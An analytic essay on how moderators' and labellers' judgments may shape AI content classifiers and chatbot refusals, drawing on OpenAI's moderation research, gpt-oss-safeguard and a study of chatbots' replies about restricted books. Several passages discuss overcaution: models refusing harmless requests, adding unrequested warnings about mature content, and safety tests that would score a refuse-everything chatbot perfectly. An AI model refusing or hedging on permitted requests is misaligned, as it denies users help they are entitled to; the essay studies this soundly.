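Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, give a much fuller account of how OpenAI built a model to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment in text. They found that imprecise instructions make labellers rely on their own judgment, and that the model learns poorly from the resulting inconsistent labels. So they divided the categories finely. For example, a derogatory stereotype counts as hateful, but quoting someone else's hate speech to comment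 on it doesn't. OpenAI also held regular sessions on texts that its auditors and the outside labellers had judged differently, and added definitions and examples to the instructions. Detailed guidelines had a similar effect on Röttger's raters.

Someone also has to choose which texts to label. Only about 3.4 percent of texts drawn at random from OpenAI's traffic broke any of the rules. To find more, Markov and colleagues had an early version of the model score a large batch. They then picked some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least sure. About 40 percent of the texts they chose this way broke a rule. The unsure cases probably include many borderline items, so labellers' convictions could influence such a training set more than a random sample of posts. (A model can also be unsure about a plain insult in an unfamiliar spelling.)

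Violations are so rare that an accuracy score can be misleading. A labeller who marked every randomly chosen text as harmless would agree with a perfect auditor nearly 97 percent of the time. For each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore checked ten texts that labellers had flagged and ten that the model gave a probability above 50 percent of breaking the rule.

A model can also learn a bias that none of its labellers had. One of OpenAI's early models classified the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training texts that contained it were hateful. All 17 labels may have been correct, so a model's bias is poor evidence that its labellers were biased.

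### What a majority vote does to a shared leaning

Researchers who have several labels for one item often take the majority's answer. This works well against careless mistakes. Suppose three raters each mislabel 10 percent of clear items, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two raters mislabel the same item. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7 percent, and the chance that all three do is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent.

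The rules don't cover the smooth digital picture of the naked president. If three raters with strict ideas about decency each delete it with a probability of 0.7, the majority label is "delete" 78 percent of the time. If three more relaxed raters each delete it with a probability of 0.4, the majority label is "delete" 35 percent of the time. Majority voting therefore widens the gap between the two groups from 30 percentage points to 43.

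In general, majority voting amplifies any choice that each rater would make more than half the time, and it filters out choices that each would make rarely. It therefore reduces how often clear rules are overridden. If each of three raters independently defies a clear rule one time in ten, the majority defies it only 2.8 percent of the time. But if most raters lean the same way on borderline items, voting strengthens that lean.

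A mixed group comes out in between:

| Strict raters (0.7) | Relaxed raters (0.4) | Chance of a "delete" label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 78% |
| 2 | 1 | 66% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 35% |

Hiring more people with the same outlook widens the gap between strict and relaxed groups of raters. Five strict raters would produce a "delete" label 84 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for five relaxed raters.

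The deletion threshold can widen this gap further. Suppose the training set contains thousands of pictures like this one, and the model can't distinguish those the majority deleted from those the majority kept. If its scores match the frequencies in the data, it will give each picture about 0.78 when the strict group did the labelling and 0.35 when the relaxed group did. A platform that deletes everything above 0.5 would delete all of the pictures with the strict group's labels and none with the relaxed group's. With a threshold of 0.9, it would automatically delete none in either case. YouTube's practice of letting software decide alone only at high confidence therefore gives borderline posts some protection, even when the labels are skewed.

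These probabilities are invented, and surveys of raters' beliefs mostly suggest smaller differences. Two groups at 0.52 and 0.50 would differ by only 3 points after a majority vote of three. Platforms may also rely on a single reviewer's decision, and then no vote would widen the gap or correct her mistakes. Markov and colleagues warn against majority votes but don't say whether OpenAI used them.

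### How labels reach a language model

A chatbot can refuse a request for several reasons, and labels affect each differently. Suppose a user asks for a bawdy limerick about a priest.

The developer may have added a safety classifier to filter the model's requests and replies. It scores the request, the reply or both, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. The user then sees a refusal, even if the model had already written a reply. These refusals depend on the labels used to train the classifier, which are the labels most like a moderator's decisions because they record whether a text breaks a policy.

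The developer may also have trained the model on examples of refusals. Someone writes or approves a polite refusal as the right answer to a request, and the model learns to answer similar requests the same way. If the person who chose the examples found jokes about priests offensive, the model might learn to refuse to write them.

Ratings of answers work less directly. A rater sees two replies to the request, one with the limerick and one declining to write it, and picks the better one. The developer then trains the model to produce more replies like the ones raters prefer. A devout rater can choose the polite refusal without saying that the limerick breaks a rule, and may think she is judging tone.

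Markov and colleagues mention another use, filtering a language model's training text. This could make the model bad at writing bawdy limericks without making it refuse to write them.

A moderator's deletion is often a poor guide to what a chatbot should refuse. A platform might remove a post containing a caste slur, but a student who asks a chatbot what the slur means should probably get an answer. A developer who treated the topic of every deleted post as forbidden would get a model that refuses far too much, even if the moderators had followed the rules perfectly.

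### Which links are documented

Platforms say publicly that they use reviewers' decisions to train their own classifiers. Google's *Transparency Report* states that these decisions "continuously train and reinforce our machines", and YouTube cites millions of data points from human reviews. Meta makes similar statements, but concedes that when reviewers spent most of their time on users' reports, many of their decisions weren't much use for improving its technology. Decisions on trivial complaints may have been among these.

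Markov and colleagues report that OpenAI's labellers worked for outside vendors, but they don't name a country. The definitions the labellers applied were largely American. For example, the category for sexual acts that would be illegal in real life mostly followed American law. Only about 5 percent of the training texts weren't in English.

Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that OpenAI used outsourced workers in Kenya, paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. Sama employed both these workers and Facebook's Ethiopian moderators, and OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had helped develop a tool for tagging problematic content, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023).

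No source links a particular AI model's refusals to the Manila moderators in *The Cleaners*, Roberts's work or the Washington Post's reporting. Those who reviewed posts for Facebook may well have helped train its enforcement software, but Meta's statements date from 2022 and later, several years after the filming, and don't mention chatbots. Shahid and colleagues report that technology companies frequently have moderators in poorer countries label training data, so the general link is plausible. A researcher would need the contractor's labels and the developer's training records to trace a moderator's belief from one Manila office to a chatbot's refusal, and companies publish neither.

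### Do models inherit moderators' convictions?

A model would pick up moderators' beliefs only if those beliefs shifted many labels in the same direction and nobody corrected the labels before training. Beliefs that shift labels in different directions partly cancel out.

Audits make this less likely. If labellers' convictions were behind a tenth of the texts they flagged as hateful, a sample of ten would include at least one such text about 65 percent of the time, so repeated audits should soon find some. OpenAI's auditors were its own staff, while the labellers worked for vendors, so the auditors were less likely to share a labeller's local idea of decency than an auditor working for the same contractor in the same city. But OpenAI treated the auditors' answers as correct, so the audits would have missed any convictions the auditors shared with each other.

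OpenAI also searched for mislabelled texts. From time to time it split the training set in two, trained a model on each half and had each model score the half it hadn't seen. OpenAI flagged a text if the model's prediction didn't match its label. This works well for finding careless mistakes but badly for finding a leaning that the raters share. Suppose a company used it on the pictures that strict raters had labelled "delete" 78 percent of the time. Both models would learn to predict deletion, and the search would flag the 22 percent that the raters had kept.

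At OpenAI, auditors checked a random portion of the flagged texts, and if more than 30 percent were mislabelled, all the flagged texts were due for relabelling. An auditor who saw nothing wrong with keeping the pictures would leave their labels alone, but one as strict as the raters would order a relabelling, which would probably change some of the remaining "keep" labels to "delete".

Markov and colleagues also used artificial examples. To stop the model from treating every mention of an ethnic group as hateful, they built 69,000 examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counted as hateful if the subject was, say, Latinos, and as safe if it was "black blanket". With these examples, the model's score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. They made up nearly a third of the some 219,000 examples in the largest training set compared. The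 templates gave OpenAI's own staff more influence, because one decision by a template's writer labelled many examples, whereas a vendor's labeller has to judge each example separately.

Labels that came from a model alone were less useful. In one test, OpenAI asked a language model to write harmful and harmless texts and labeled each one on the assumption that it matched the request. Adding many of these texts made the classifier worse. OpenAI therefore still needed people to label its data in 2022, although newer models may be better at labeling.

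### Classifiers that read the policy

A more radical way to limit labellers' influence is to give the model the written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from what the labelled examples have in common. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released for public download in October 2025, takes a written policy and the text to be judged, and returns a decision and its reasoning. A forum that decides to allow slurs when users quote them can change a sentence in its policy instead of collecting thousands of new labels. OpenAI now also trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment.

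The best objection to the idea that AI models inherit moderators' convictions is that a moderator's beliefs can't define the rule if her past decisions no longer do. But other people's judgment still matters at several points.

A model that follows a written policy would enforce even a rule that reflected its writer's politics, as Santos suspected MegaTech's rules on war footage did. If the policy doesn't cover a case, such as whether a prayer for a dead militant counts as praise, the model will fall back on what it learned in training. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, was trained partly with rewards for matching the correct judgments of human experts. OpenAI doesn't say who these experts were or how it settled their disagreements.

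Somebody also has to write the labels used to test the models. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models' answers with a "golden set" of such labels. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model matched it 46.3 percent of the time, Safety Reasoner 52.2 percent and an ordinary model of the same family 32.5 percent. The scores are low partly because a model had to be right under several policies at once. With five policies, a model that was right about each 86 percent of the time, independently, would score about 47 percent. A mismatch could mean that the model misread a policy or that the golden label is debatable, and we can't tell which from the score.

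Old labels can remain in use for years. OpenAI also tested the models on the dataset that Markov and colleagues released in 2022, using its current policies and adapting one of them to later changes. People who labelled those texts in 2022 therefore helped determine which model looked best in 2025.

OpenAI also uses language models to grade its models' replies to forbidden requests, and it reports the share of replies that are not unsafe. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score, so this test wouldn't show whether a prudish rater had taught a model to refuse harmless limericks. Checking for that would require a separate set of harmless requests, and somebody would have to decide which requests are harmless.

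Traditional classifiers are still in use. OpenAI found that those trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Applying a written policy with a reasoning model is also slow and takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out texts about topics such as biology or self-harm. Safety Reasoner, the model that reads the policy, examines only those texts, so it never checks the ones that the small classifiers miss.

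Policy-reading models have a great advantage over human moderators for research. A researcher can give a model 200 posts under one policy, change a single sentence of the policy and run the posts again, whereas a moderator can't forget the old rule and judge the same posts afresh. If the new policy clearly permits quoted slurs and the model still flags them, something other than the policy is affecting its decisions. The model's written reasoning may offer a clue, though OpenAI warns that it can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

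### What chatbots do when asked about restricted books

In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) tested how six AI models handle material that many people find offensive. They chose 200 books that Americans had formally asked schools or libraries to restrict, such as *Gender Queer* and *Beloved*, and 200 with no recorded complaint. In February 2026 they asked each model 17 questions about each book. The models refused to answer 30 of the 40,800 questions (0.07 percent), and 27 of those refusals concerned books in the first group.

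The models added warnings, for example about mature content, instead of refusing. The warnings appeared in about 45 percent of replies about restricted books and 33 percent of replies about other books. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The warnings are harder to interpret than the refusals. The largest gap, 19 points, came from asking the model to explain why a book "has been challenged or restricted", which implies that people have objected to it. Yu and colleagues counted warnings by searching for words such as "explicit", so a reply that merely reported a complaint about explicit scenes could count as a warning.

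They conclude that the models exaggerate the link between restricted books and sex. By their estimate, about 65 percent of the restricted books contain sexual content, but 87.5 percent of the replies mention it. For the other books, the figures are about 5 and 44.5 percent. In both groups, the replies mentioned sexual content more often than the books contained it, and the gap between the groups was smaller in the replies (43 points) than in the books (60 points).

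Yu and colleagues studied the output of six models, and their remarks about annotators are background. They write that models' ideological positions reflect the demographics and values of the people who annotated data for them, but they take this from earlier work by Santurkar and others and did not test it. They had no information about who had labelled or rated anything for the six models. They also acknowledge that the warnings could come from the text used to train the models before any safety training, from human feedback, or from both.

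A model trained on news reports about book complaints could learn to attach warnings without help from labellers. The warnings would then reflect the convictions of Americans who wrote to a school or library, with no input from moderators in Manila.

The very low refusal rate is still evidence against a simple version of the inheritance argument. If labellers' disapproval of sex had made these models avoid the subject altogether, the models should have refused to discuss *Fifty Shades of Grey* far more often. But a well-known book is an easy case, and the study doesn't show how the models would respond to a request to write an erotic story or judge a nude picture.

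### Keeping disagreement in the data

If raters disagree because the rules leave a question open, a single label hides the disagreement. Markov and colleagues worked hard to make labellers agree, but warn that majority votes can suppress the opinions of marginalised groups. They cite a 2016 study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. If many crowd workers and a few activists voted with equal weight, the crowd workers would nearly always win.

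One proposal is to keep every rater's answer. The dataset would record that seven of ten raters wanted to delete the picture, and the model would learn to predict each rater's answer instead of the majority's. Markov and colleagues report that Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran tried this in a 2021 study. Their model matched or outperformed models trained on combined labels, and its uncertainty tended to be higher where people disagreed. A platform could use such a model to send disputed pictures to a person and delete only those that nearly everyone would delete.

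Some disagreements between annotators are worth keeping because both sides are right. A Swahili expert told Shahid and colleagues about a word that means "I could not recognize you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in another. Annotators from the two regions would label the same sentence differently, but current training methods reduce their answers to one label.

Other disagreements are mistakes. If one rater deletes an oil painting that the rules clearly allow, keeping her answer in the data would treat her override of the rules as a legitimate opinion. It would make more sense to keep disagreements about borderline items and correct those about clear ones, but someone would have to decide which items are borderline.

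Keeping a record of raters' disagreement also can't add views that none of them held. If all the raters are strict, the data will show about 70 percent in favour of deleting the digital picture, but won't show that only 40 percent of a different group would have agreed. The platform must also still choose a threshold, because a vote of seven to three doesn't settle whether the picture should stay up.

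### When AI replaces the reviewers

In January 2025 Meta disclosed that it had started using large language models to provide a second opinion, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside vendors and promised to deploy the new systems only after they had consistently outperformed its current methods (Meta, 2026). The systems are meant to take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content and countering scammers and drug dealers who keep changing their tactics. Meta was beginning to deploy them by the time of its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

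People will still write the policies and train and test the systems. Meta also reserves some decisions for them, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. It plans to strengthen its own specialised staff. Much of the human judgment therefore moves from contractors' offices to a smaller group at the company.

Meta reports that in early tests its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. It doesn't say who decided what counted as a mistake. Complaints about moderators' cultural standards have been most plausible for sexual content. But identifying solicitation is very different from judging a painted nude, and the improvement could come as much from the AI not tiring as from it applying different standards.

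Meta compares its AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. This is a sensible test of whether the AI has learned to do the job, but it is poorly suited to detecting convictions those reviewers share, because an AI that copied the reviewers exactly would appear to make no mistakes.

Replacing many reviewers with one model also changes the kind of mistake a platform makes. With a thousand moderators, the decision on a borderline picture depends partly on who reviews it. A single model treats nearly identical pictures much more consistently. If it has learned to be too strict about them, it will repeat that error across the platform, but a company that notices the problem can also correct it everywhere.

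Fewer reviewers will also produce fewer new labels, which matters because hateful language changes. A researcher on Swahili told Shahid and colleagues that during Kenya's election violence of 2007 and 2008 people often used *madoadoa*, "spots", to spread hatred. By the 2022 election they had switched to *sipangwi*, "I am not told what to do", the title of a popular song. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online and can adapt to regional code words, but its test results include none for hate speech in any language. A classifier trained on labels from the earlier election would probably miss *sipangwi*, and one that reads a policy would have to recognise that the phrase had become a threat.
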